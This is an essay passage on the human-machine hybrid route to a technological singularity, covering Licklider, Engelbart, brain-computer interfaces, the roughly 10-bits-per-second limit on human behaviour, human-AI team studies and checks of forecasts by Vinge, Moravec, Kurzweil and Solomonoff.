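In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership between people and computers. He modeled it on the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, neither of which can live without the other. People would set the goals, form hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between.

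His evidence was a record he kept of his own working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into preparing to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. In one case he spent several hours putting the results of six experiments into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. If a computer had done all the preparation instantly, he would have worked about 6.7 times as fast (1/0.15). He was the only subject, and he hoped he was not typical.

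Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He conceded that machines would probably do most thinking better than people in the distant future, but looked forward to a "fairly long interim" before then. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do little thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. He thought that left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

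The word "cyborg" dates from the same year and originally had little to do with intelligence. Clynes and Kline (1960), in *Cyborgs and Space*, used it for a person with added devices that regulate the body unconsciously, so that the person can survive in a new environment. They printed a photograph of a rat with a small pump under its skin that slowly released a drug. An astronaut's version might measure his blood pressure, compare it with a target and inject a drug to correct any difference. The aim was to free him from monitoring his own body so that he could explore and think. The definition therefore covers a diabetic whose insulin pump is controlled by a glucose sensor, but not a scientist who uses a supercomputer.

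In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who later invented the computer mouse, sought to increase people's ability to understand and solve complex problems. He had described the same programme at greater length a year earlier, treating the thinker as a system made up of a trained human being, language, methods and tools. Amplified intelligence would belong to the whole system, and the person's native intelligence could stay the same. His approach therefore differs from that of people who want to raise intelligence through genes.

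Engelbart fastened a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it, to find out how much a tool affects thought. Writing was slow and tiring, and the letters came out large. He suspected that a civilisation with only such pencils would have kept fewer records and developed different ideas. He expected better tools to have similarly wide effects. A machine that made it easy to rearrange old drafts would let people write differently, which would let them manage more complicated arguments, and so on up to the hardest work they do.

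In 1993, Vinge counted every improvement in access to information as a small gain over natural intelligence. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get the maximum score on any written intelligence test. But if that were enough to make someone superhuman, the singularity would have happened decades ago without much disruption. Intelligence amplification (IA) needs a higher threshold, such as the ability to make discoveries that no unaided group of people could make, and its supporters rarely specify one.

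The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a tool can be part of a mind. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory, and counted the notebook as part of his mind. Critics reply that a tool can help someone think without being part of the thinker. The answer affects who deserves credit for a discovery, but not what a chemist and her software will discover.

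### Kurzweil's merger

Ray Kurzweil predicts that people will connect to computers much more closely than screens allow. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he described microscopic robots that would enter the brain through its blood vessels, exchange signals with neurons and link them to computers outside. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he still expected this to begin in the 2030s and still dated the singularity to 2045, when the merger would have expanded human intelligence about a millionfold.

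The brain would contribute very little of that total. Suppose the brain and the added computers start with equal processing power, and the computers' power doubles every year. After ten years the brain supplies one part in 1,025, and after twenty about one part in a million. Kurzweil accepts that our intelligence would become mostly nonbiological, but he regards the result as human because it would grow continuously out of human lives.

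Even if continuity preserves a person's identity, the biological part may no longer do anything useful. A small part can matter, as a rudder does on a ship, but only if the rest responds to it. Vinge doubted that continuity would preserve identity, asking what fellow feeling a mind that had grown vastly for thousands of years could have with the one it started as.

Vinge also thought that fast links between brains and machines would be hard to engineer. He considered slow links feasible, because people could learn to use them even if the electrodes were not precisely placed. A link at 100 bits a second would be of great use to people paralysed by a stroke. Plugging into the optic nerve might give a million bits a second, but engineers would have to know the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous number of electrodes exactly. Adding a fast connection alongside the brain's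 existing ones looked far harder still. He suggested trying it in animal embryos, because their brains could grow around the electrodes, while an adult's brain has already finished most of that growth.

### The convergence programme of 2002

Kurzweil's devices would need nanotechnology to build them, biology to keep them safe in the body, computing to run them and cognitive science to interpret the signals. Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge of the US National Science Foundation promoted this combination, known as NBIC, in *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002). They argued that the fields could merge because all were beginning to work with structures a few billionths of a metre across. At that scale, the same instruments can handle parts of both cells and chips.

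Their report suggested that fast connections between brains and machines might transform factory work and driving within ten to twenty years, but they had transformed neither by 2022, when the twenty years ended. The United States never gave NBIC a national programme as large as the one for nanotechnology that Roco had helped to set up. In 2004, an expert group advising the European Commission objected to the emphasis on improving individuals and proposed directing the same sciences at shared social goals. The National Science Foundation later adopted "convergence research" as a general policy, but by then the term mostly meant teams from several disciplines working on one problem, and human enhancement was no longer the main focus.

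Roco and Bainbridge were right that useful devices would need several sciences at once. Every brain implant that decodes speech combines surgery, electronics, neuroscience and machine learning. But this is no reason to expect acceleration, because a device that depends on four fields can't be developed faster than the slowest of them allows. Here the slowest is probably neuroscience, which has to explain what the neurons' signals mean.

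### What brain implants do now

A brain–computer interface records signals from neurons, and software uses them to infer what the user is trying to do. In a trial at the University of California, Davis, surgeons put 256 electrodes into the brain of a man whose speech had become almost unintelligible because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles. When he tries to speak, words appear on a screen. The researchers reported in a 2025 preprint that he had used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, at an average of 56 words a minute. Another team placed 253 electrodes on the surface of the brain of a woman who had lost her speech after a stroke, giving her a synthetic voice that produced about 47 words a minute.

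Neuralink, co-founded by Elon Musk, makes an implant with 1,024 electrodes that lets people with paralysis move a cursor by thinking about it. The company said in January 2026 that it had enrolled 21 people in its trials. Most trials of this kind are small and have no control group, because they test whether an implant is safe and works at all.

These devices restore abilities that people have lost through injury or disease. None has raised anyone's intelligence above the normal range, and the trials don't aim to. The nearest thing to enhancement may be a 2018 experiment on people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains. Researchers stimulated a region involved in memory with patterns based on each person's successful recall, and scores on memory tests rose by about a third. But epilepsy often impairs memory, so the stimulation may also have restored a lost ability.

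### Ten bits a second

More electrodes would help only if the connection is what slows people down. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that it usually isn't. They estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Their first example is a skilled typist who copies 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so at five characters to a word she produces

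2 words a second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second.

By the same arithmetic, the man at Davis produces about 4.7 bits a second, compared with about 13 for someone giving a talk at 160 words a minute.

The limit does not seem to come from how fast people can move their fingers or tongue. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solve it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and a record holder memorised one in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second with hardly any movement. Other results in Zheng and Meister's survey range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The eyes and other senses take in about a billion bits a second.

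If the delay is in forming the thought, a neural interface won't remove it. *Thinking Slowly*, an announcement of Zheng and Meister's research by their university, Caltech, says that people would communicate through such an interface at the same 10 bits a second. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get round the limit. Most of the capacity of Vinge's 100-bit-a-second link would then go unused.

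The number depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites measurements of speech at about 39 bits a second by its sounds and 13 by its words. This threefold difference hardly matters compared with the hundred-million-fold gap between the senses and behaviour.

A better objection is that people do a great deal without thinking about it. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), but added that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. A blog post from Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, has a rough calculation. Take 14 groups of joints, allow each only ten positions, and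 record them ten times a second. Describing a person's posture then takes

14 × log₂10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits a second.

This is an upper limit on the information in the movement, because joints move together and a posture now largely predicts the posture a tenth of a second later. Even so, an implant might use the brain's skill at controlling a body, for instance by letting someone operate an extra arm, which would help a surgeon more than a mathematician. *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a post by the company's founder, Matt Angle, puts the bottleneck at under 50 bits a second across a wide range of mental tasks. Angle doubts stories in which implants let people transcend their limits, even though his company makes implants and might be expected to favor such stories.

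*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that all existing estimates come from people using their natural bodies and a fixed way of doing the task. A brain that grew up with another kind of output might do better. Nobody has tested this, and the paper suggests that a person's next decision may not speed up as much as the interface does.

A slow channel can still carry important decisions. Twenty bits are enough to pick one option out of a million, so a person sending 10 bits a second could steer a very powerful machine by making such a choice every two seconds. The writer David Brin, as Vinge paraphrases him, imagined a similar division of labour, in which computers supply the processing power and the organic brain supplies desires and goals.

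But people also have to understand the options. If a machine writes a 100,000-word plan in a minute, a person who reads 250 words a minute needs nearly seven hours to check it. If she asks for a summary instead, she relies on the machine to select what matters.

### If people do 5 per cent of the work

Suppose that people must do a share h of a job at their old speed, while machines do the rest s times as fast. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

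1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s).

This is the general form of Amdahl's law.

| Share that people must do | Machines 10 times as fast | Machines 100 times as fast | Machines take no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (Licklider's own thinking) | 4.3 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If people still do 5 per cent of the work, it can never go more than twenty times as fast. That would still fit a century of research into five years. But once machines are a few hundred times as fast as people, speeding them up further adds almost nothing, so an intelligence explosion would soon stall.

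Adding workers freed from other tasks, as in Binder's argument about robots, helps with independent decisions but not with a chain in which each decision depends on the one before. For such a chain, either people must become faster or they must make a smaller share of the decisions.

Doubling human speed would raise the limit on the hybrid's speedup from twentyfold to fortyfold. Kurzweil expects this kind of gain from merging humans with machines, but a fixed human limit of 10 bits a second would rule it out. Cutting the human share of the work from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would raise the limit to a hundredfold by giving machines most of the work that humans still do. As that share approaches zero, the hybrid becomes more like an AI with a human client.

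Competition would push in that direction. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that whoever forbids it merely lets someone else get it first. A laboratory that kept people in charge of 5 per cent of its research would fall behind one that did not, unless those people noticeably improved the results.

### Do people improve the result?

In 1993 Vinge suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. Garry Kasparov played a match in 1998 in which each player used a computer. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an open tournament against teams that included grandmasters. For some years a good team could beat the best program playing alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little, if anything.

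Chess could be a special case, so studies of other tasks are more informative. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It also did worse on decisions, such as spotting fake reviews, than on creating something, such as a text or an image.

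A weaker partner can do harm by overruling a stronger one that is right. Suppose an AI diagnoses 90 per cent of cases correctly and a doctor 80 per cent. If she overrules it in a tenth of cases, chosen more or less at random, the pair is right in 89 per cent (0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 80). The pair beats the AI only if she is right more often than the AI in the cases where she overrules it. She therefore has to know when the AI is likely to be wrong, which is difficult if it draws on more medical knowledge than she has.

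The 106 experiments had all appeared by mid-2023, and many tested simple systems that gave predictions but could not hold a conversation. Later trials with language models found a similar problem. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave difficult cases to 50 doctors. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, and those with only ordinary reference materials scored 74. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Bean and colleagues (2025) asked 1,298 members of the British public to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios. Language models working alone identified a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people without them. Users often left out important details or did not recognise the right answer among several suggestions.

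These results count against the idea that coupling alone produces intelligence, but they mostly concern people who had little practice with the system. Better-designed cooperation can work, as it did in a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. Software sorted the scans by risk, and one radiologist read most of them while two read those with the highest risk. The radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers than under standard screening and had 44 per cent fewer scans to read. The trial had no group in which software read the scans alone, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists contributed.

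The experimenters knew the correct answer to each of these tasks, so none of the tasks tested whether people are needed to decide what is worth doing, the role Licklider and Brin gave them. People might therefore still set a hybrid's goals long after they had stopped improving its answers. Vinge thought that even superhuman machines might keep ordinary humans as a backup in case of disaster, though that would not make humans part of the superintelligence.

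### Hybrids without superintelligence

Two other accounts keep the union of humans and machines but drop the idea of an intelligence explosion. Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, describe society as a network of agents that includes slightly augmented people, cyborgs, self-driving cars and whole companies. They think the interactions among these agents matter more than the capability of any one agent, which makes their account similar to the global brain framing. They also prefer the term "intelligence expansion" to "intelligence explosion", because the process they describe began when humans first made tools and includes gradual growth as well as sudden jumps.

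In *Rise of the humanbot*, the biologist Ricard Solé (2017) looks instead at one person paired with one robot. He doubts that implants will greatly expand our minds or that intelligent machines will arrive soon. He expects an earlier change from robots that are not intelligent but can learn, talk and keep a person company for years. His main example is a person with dementia whose robot stores names, places and family stories. As the person's memory fails, more and more of these memories remain only in the robot.

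The danger comes from feedback between the man and the robot. The robot learns the stories from the man, who already misremembers some of them, works out for itself which ones belong together, and repeats them to him. He comes to believe the altered version and tells it back. Solé suggests that small distortions might grow this way until the two share a memory that differs greatly from the man's original. Solé calls the pair a "humanbot" and thinks the boundary between them could eventually disappear.

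People already form attachments to robots. Some have held funerals for Aibo robot dogs that could no longer be repaired, and studies have found that Paro, a robot seal, reduces anxiety in patients with dementia. Attachment is much weaker than a shared memory, however, and Solé has no experiment showing that memories merge. His idea that the change could be abrupt comes from simple models of neural networks, which can suddenly lose their stored memories when damage passes a certain point.

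Language models can now hold the conversations Solé described, and some store what their users tell them. They can also do much that most people would call intelligent, so he may have been wrong to expect the humanbot before intelligent machines. The humanbot would not be a singularity in the usual sense, because a man with dementia and his robot might together remember less than a healthy person does. Solé raises more personal questions, such as whether the man's family should leave the robot running after he dies, since any new experience could overwrite what it has kept of him.

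## How the five framings differ in what they predict

Predicting that people will merge with their machines is different from predicting that robots will replace people, and later observers could tell which prediction was right. The table compares the five framings on six such points, two of which use distinctions from Sandberg. The first is whether a singularity is local, with one system or small group pulling ahead, or global, with the whole economy changing together. The second is whether it runs at the speed of computers, hardware development, human lives or history.

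| | Biological | Cybernetic | Informatic | Robotic | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What becomes superintelligent | People with selected or edited genes | The network of people and machines | Software | Machines that can make more machines | A person joined to a computer |
| How fast | Over generations | Over decades | Months to years, once AI does the research | Doubling every year or two, once production is automatic | Over decades, as interfaces improve |
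| Local or worldwide | Starts in the families that use it | Worldwide | Local if one system leads, worldwide if copies spread | Starts in one industrial region and spreads | Starts with individual users |
| Main bottleneck | Children take decades to grow up | Conflict and instability | Chips for experiments | Manual skill, chips and energy | The slow human part |
| First visible sign | Selected children clearly outperform their siblings | The network corrects worldwide problems that nobody manages | Software efficiency doubles in less and less time | A factory builds and repairs robots without workers | Pairs make discoveries that neither people nor AI can make alone |
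| What happens to humans | Some become superintelligent | They become parts of a larger whole | It depends on whether they can control the software | They retire, or robots replace them | They merge, and do a shrinking share of the thinking |

The evolutionary version of the biological framing has no column because its supporters mostly expect the next step to come from machines.

People could easily miss the first sign. Sandberg describes a model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which machines improve at a constant rate. For example, if a machine starts at zero on some test and gains 5 points a year, while all humans score between 95 and 105, it loses to everyone for 19 years and catches up with the best two years later. Anyone who compared it only with people would report a sudden leap.

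The last row depends on more than the science behind each framing. Eden concludes that in nearly all careful accounts, superintelligent AI is dangerous because it is indifferent to people, not because it would rebel like the robots in films. Vinge thought that extinction might not be the worst outcome. He imagined a world that still used minds of roughly human ability, some of them built into larger systems only to process signals.

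### A system that can do AI research but has no hands

Suppose a system takes over all the research at an AI company but cannot do physical work. In the informatic framing, this is how a singularity would start. In the robotic framing, little has changed yet, because people still mine the copper and run the chip factories. In the hybrid framing, the result is Eden's AI scenario rather than intelligence amplification, because people no longer do the research. A cybernetician would ask whether the system has changed how people and firms coordinate, and Pearce would ask whether it can simulate a human body well enough to test gene edits.

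Part of this disagreement is about facts. One is how much research can speed up on a fixed stock of chips, which is the question behind the estimates of r. Another is how much the lack of hands matters, since a system that earns money can pay people to build things. It would still have to wait for factories, and we could measure how long.

The remaining differences are about what the word "singularity" means. Suppose AI research runs thirty times as fast for two years, then stalls because of a chip shortage, and daily life hardly changes. Someone who follows Vinge could call this a singularity if the AI system's intelligence exceeded ours. Someone who follows Ulam, and looks for a break in human affairs, would say that no singularity had happened, even if the two agreed on every measurement.

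The kind of mind the system had would also matter to Vinge. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that runs faster, which would include a system that did only what good human researchers do, at higher speed. He thought our best guesses about life after the singularity should start from "strong superhumanity", a mind different in kind from ours.

### Scientists with 15 more IQ points

Fifteen IQ points is one standard deviation. If scores vary as much among scientists as in the general population, the average member of the new generation would score higher than about five-sixths of today's scientists. Few members of that generation would be more able than anyone now alive.

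Under all five framings, this is not a singularity by itself. Even Pearce considers improvement over generations too slow to count. The framings differ in what the scientists would speed up. In the biological framing, the important result would be better embryo selection, and the next round would take another 25 years. In the informatic framing, the scientists matter mainly because they would bring AI closer. If they worked 20 per cent faster, a wait of twenty years would shrink to a little under seventeen. They might also design better robot hands. They would help a hybrid if its human part contributes judgement, but much less if the limit is how fast people can read and decide. Heylighen would presumably expect at least as much from better ways of sharing results as from better scientists.

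Nobody has a good estimate of how much more research people do when they are 15 points more able. Whether the result would count as a singularity is a separate question about what the word means. People who use "singularity" for accelerating change in general would see the new scientists as part of one already under way, as universities and the printing press were. People who reserve the word for superhuman minds could accept the same estimate and still not call the result a singularity.

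### A network that solves what none of its members understands

The third case seems to fit the cybernetic framing well, since it closely resembles Heylighen's global brain, but something like it already exists. In 2015 more than 5,000 physicists signed a paper on the mass of the Higgs boson, and it is very unlikely that any of them could have explained every part of the detectors and the analysis. If the singularity only requires a group to solve problems that no member understands, it may already have happened. Heylighen needs a higher threshold, such as solving problems that no earlier organisation could have solved.

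Removing parts of the network would settle several of the factual disagreements:

- If it did just as well without the people, the informatic framing would describe it best.
- If it did much worse without either the people or the AI agents, it would be a true hybrid.
- If it stopped when human technicians went home, supporters of the robotic framing could say that it still depended on human hands.
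- If its members could no longer live without it, it would begin to meet Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's test for a major transition in evolution.

Researchers could try the first two tests by randomly assigning problems to teams with and without people, but nobody could run the last two on the whole world.

Those tests would not settle whether the network itself is intelligent. Heylighen would say it is, while someone who thinks of intelligence as a property of a single mind would call it a very effective organisation. Both might predict that the network would produce exactly the same proofs and medicines. Vinge avoids the dispute in his 1993 list by counting a network that "wakes up" together with its users as one of four routes.

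### Vinge and Moravec on schedule

Vinge believed in 1993 that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, but that period ended in March 2023 without it. He also made a looser forecast: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He was right about 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. I. J. Good was further off, since he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century.

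In 2010, Vinge kept his predicted dates but described the event as the arrival of creatures who "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension", which is a harder test to meet than his 1993 wording. AI systems now solve some open problems in mathematics, yet GPT-6 fails debugging tasks that experienced people finish in days. If even one such weakness lasted, the 2010 prediction would fail, though people could still argue about whether the 1993 one had.

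Hans Moravec's predictions were good for hardware but poor for robots. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that cheap machines would reach 100 million MIPS, his estimate of the brain's computing power, in the 2020s. Graphics cards costing less than $1,000 passed that speed in 2020, if we count the simple, low-precision operations that AI programs use.

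In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) thought that a decade of faster computers should make reptile-like machines possible, which points to about 2001. Eight years later, in *Rise of the Robots*, he moved the date to 2010, when he expected "mobile robots as big as people", with roughly the mind of a lizard, to do the dusting and take out the garbage. No such robot was on sale in 2010, and general-purpose household robots are still unreliable today. He was right about the first step, a small vacuum cleaner that would learn its way around a home and return to a dock to recharge. Companies have since sold tens of millions of them, but the profits have not yet led to the cleaning robots with arms that he expected next.

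His main forecast, for 2040, is "a freely moving machine with the intellectual capabilities of a human being". It is too early to check. The remaining fourteen years may be enough to develop the intellect, but his record so far gives more reason to doubt the freely moving body.

### Kurzweil's two dates

Ray Kurzweil's best-known forecasts are for dates still in the future, but some of his nearer-term ones can now be checked. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) expected $1,000 to buy 10 quadrillion calculations a second by 2020, which he considered enough to match the brain. On Binder's figures, that much computing power still cost about $140,000 in 2026 as part of a data-centre server. It would cost less in a home computer, but still more than $1,000.

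He also wrote in 2005 that the power of information technology was doubling about every year. He later calculated in *The Singularity is Nearer* that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005. Over the roughly 18 years between the two figures, that is a doubling about every 16 months. Yearly doubling would have given a factor of 262,000.

Kurzweil thought it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, but no such models exist. He expected them to supply many of the methods for human-level AI. Researchers developed language models without them, so he may turn out to be right about when human-level AI arrives, although he was largely wrong about how it would be developed.

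That date is 2029, and he has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Under the rules given in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges each hold two-hour text conversations with a computer and with three people. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and rank at least as high for humanness as two of the three people.

Machines have passed much shorter tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat with a human and a machine at once for five minutes and then pick the human. They picked GPT-4.5, which had been told to adopt a humanlike persona, 73 per cent of the time. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) describes a later version with 15-minute games, in which judges correctly identified Llama 3.1 in 44 per cent of games and GPT-5 in 41 per cent. The machines still did better than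 chance, but by less. Because the two studies tested different models, we can't tell whether the extra ten minutes made the difference. Kurzweil's conversations would last two hours. His chances look good compared with 2002, when chatbots were much weaker, but judges who know what to look for might still identify the machine in that time.

Kurzweil has kept the other date, 2045, but changed what he predicts for it. In 2005 he defined the singularity as the point where technical progress becomes so fast that "unenhanced human intelligence will be unable to follow it". He predicted that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. In a later statement, in Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, he predicted that people would multiply their own intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. By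 2024 he had lowered the factor to the millions.

These are different quantities. If everyone alive became a million times as intelligent, the total would still be about a thousandth of Kurzweil's 2005 forecast. The singularity has also moved from the informatic framing to the hybrid one. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, his forecasts for 2029 and for the singularity appear to have the same justification, so if human-level AI has not arrived by 2029, confidence in a 2045 singularity should fall too.

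### Solomonoff's infinity point

The most detailed early forecast came from Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training who worked on the mathematics of learning from data. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, set out a chain of milestones that he labelled with letters:

- B: a general theory of problem solving;
- C: a machine that can usefully work on improving itself;
- D: a machine that can read almost any English text and store most of what it says;
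- E: a machine about as able as a human in the fields it was designed for;
- F: a machine about as able as the whole computer science community;
- G: a machine many times as able as that community.

He then calculated the time from F to G. Let c be the size of the community, people and machines together, starting at 1. Let R be the yearly spending on machine researchers, as a share of what it would cost at the start to build a whole second community. He assumed that computing power per dollar was doubling every four years and that a larger community would make it double faster. This gives

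c′ = A(c² − 1)/2 + R, with A = 0.1733.

Because c is squared, growth is hyperbolic, as in the models of von Foerster and Kremer. In Solomonoff's model, c becomes infinite after 4.6 years if R is 1, after 11.1 years if R is 0.1, and after 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the machines' own work.

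To estimate a date, he guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand brains' worth would then have cost $100 billion, and forty years of falling prices would reduce that to $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year makes R 0.1 and puts the "infinity point" in about 2036. He did not expect a literal infinity, but thought hundredfold growth in those 11 years very likely.

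The calculation assumes that the software exists. Solomonoff considered milestone B the most critical bottleneck and estimated that it would take anywhere from 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely. The likely range ended in 2010 without the kind of theory he wanted. Researchers evidently found a way around the bottleneck, since they reached milestone D with language models and arguably C as well, now that AI systems do part of the work of improving AI.

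Milestone F shows a weakness in Solomonoff's equation. Chan and his colleagues estimate that OpenAI can already run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers on tasks of up to eight hours, 2,000 times Solomonoff's ten thousand. Yet AI has not matched the computer science community, because many projects don't break up into eight-hour tasks. The equation cannot show this because it treats researchers as interchangeable.

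The economist John Quiggin complains that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always twenty years away. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) republishes his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book and says the book contained nearly all of today's claims. The comparison with fusion fits Moravec's predictions about household robots, but it is unfair to Vinge and Kurzweil, who have not changed their predicted dates for decades and so can still be proved wrong.

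### Current forecasts and what they count

Forecasters today mostly ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead of the "singularity". AGI roughly means an AI that can do most of what people can, but forecasters define it in very different ways.

In July 2026, Metaculus, a website that pools the public's forecasts, listed August 2028 as the date for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first "general" AI. The weakly general AI must be a single system that can pass a typed Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well in a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game. The general AI must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, pass knowledge and programming tests, and assemble a complicated model car from written instructions.

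The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), is much more cautious. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

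The AI Futures Project focuses on AI research, and one of its milestones is an AI that could replace all of a company's programmers. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead put the doubling time of AI's time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months. If the 16-hour horizon that METR found for Mythos Preview grew at that pace, AI could handle tasks a working month long by about the middle of 2027. This date is an extrapolation, not the group's forecast for its milestone.

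Breadth explains the gap between 2032 and 2050 better than embodiment does. The Metaculus definition requires a system to build a physical object, while the institute's requires no physical work, so embodiment alone would make the Metaculus date later. But a machine could pass the handful of tests Metaculus sets and still be poor at a job such as divorce law. The experts probably also expect slower progress than the Metaculus forecasters do. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress.

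### Which framings can be true together

In 2010 Vinge described his routes as concurrent and interacting. If each framing claims only that its route could contribute, all ten pairs are compatible. Framings conflict when someone claims that one route is enough or that another cannot work. Five pairs have strong versions that conflict in this way. Yudkowsky found the same pattern among his three schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

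| Pair | Both can be true if | Both cannot be true if |
|---|---|---|
| Informatic and robotic | Software improves first and then designs the robots | Intelligence needs a body from the start |
| Informatic and hybrid | People and AI work together until AI outgrows them | People always remain essential to the best thinking |
| Informatic and biological | More able scientists write better software | Only a living brain can be superintelligent |
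| Informatic and cybernetic | Many AI systems spread through the economy | Intelligence must stay spread across the whole network |
| Robotic and hybrid | People merge with computers while robots do the manual work | Robots replace people entirely |

Five of the ten pairs of framings conflict. The informatic framing is in four of them because, in its strong version, software alone is enough to produce a singularity. The other five pairs have no obvious conflict. People with edited genes could also have brain implants, belong to a worldwide network and own factories that build more factories.

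### Are the framings paradigms?

The framings can reasonably be called paradigms in Kuhn's sense, because each has its own model case and its own idea of good evidence. The model cases, which supporters return to, are the rise of humans, the steersman, the program that rewrites itself, Moravec's retina, and Licklider's record of his working day. As for evidence, a geneticist wants comparisons of siblings, for example, while Brooks wants a robot hand that works in a stranger's kitchen.

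But Kuhn's scientists usually work within one paradigm at a time, while these writers combine several. Moravec called his robots our descendants, expected the market to select among them, and used computing power to predict when they would arrive. He and Kurzweil also used almost the same evidence. Moravec's 1998 chart shows the computing power that $1,000 bought in 150 machines since 1900, and Kurzweil used a similar chart to argue for a law of evolution. People from all five framings could also agree in advance on what to measure in most of the test cases, so their predictions can be compared.

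The strongest reason not to call the five framings paradigms is that none of them has a solved problem about the singularity itself. Genetics and control engineering have many solved problems, such as inheritance in peas and temperature control with thermostats, but nobody has shown that the solutions carry over to minds greater than ours. The framings are therefore not paradigms in Kuhn's sense. They are closer to the competing schools he found in immature fields, and in practice they often serve as rival guesses about which bottleneck matters most.

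One part of Kuhn's account does fit, because "intelligence" means different things in different framings. No measurement could therefore settle whether the worldwide network in the third test case is a mind, but people can avoid the problem by saying what they expect the network to do.

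## Why each framing attracts the people it does

People's guesses about the bottleneck often follow from their work. A programmer thinks of better algorithms, a roboticist of better robot hands, and a geneticist of better embryos. Each framing also offers a different benefit that its supporters want.

### What the framings offer

The evolutionary framing lets people see their work as part of cosmic history. Kurzweil divides the past and future into six epochs, which begin with matter and end when intelligence fills the universe, so an engineer who improves a chip is continuing a process that the first cells started. His trend lines were also useful to him as an inventor, because he needed to know when components would be cheap enough for the products he had in mind. In 2009 he and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis launched Singularity University, which teaches executives to plan around such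 trends. The religion scholar Geraci reports in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

People drawn to genetic enhancement want control over their own nature. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, the sociologist Hughes (2012) finds the same wish in a 1486 speech by Pico della Mirandola, in which God tells mankind to choose its own form. Many of today's advocates are philosophers and bioethicists. The philosopher David Pearce, for example, founded the World Transhumanist Association with Nick Bostrom in the late 1990s. Transhumanists believe that people can and should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind.

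Cybernetics offers a collective purpose. Valentin Turchin, who helped found the Moscow branch of Amnesty International before he emigrated, hoped people could integrate without giving up their freedom. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin had earlier imagined humanity joining into a single thinking layer around the Earth and finally uniting with God. Hughes notes that the futurist John Smart often compares his own version of the global brain with Teilhard's.

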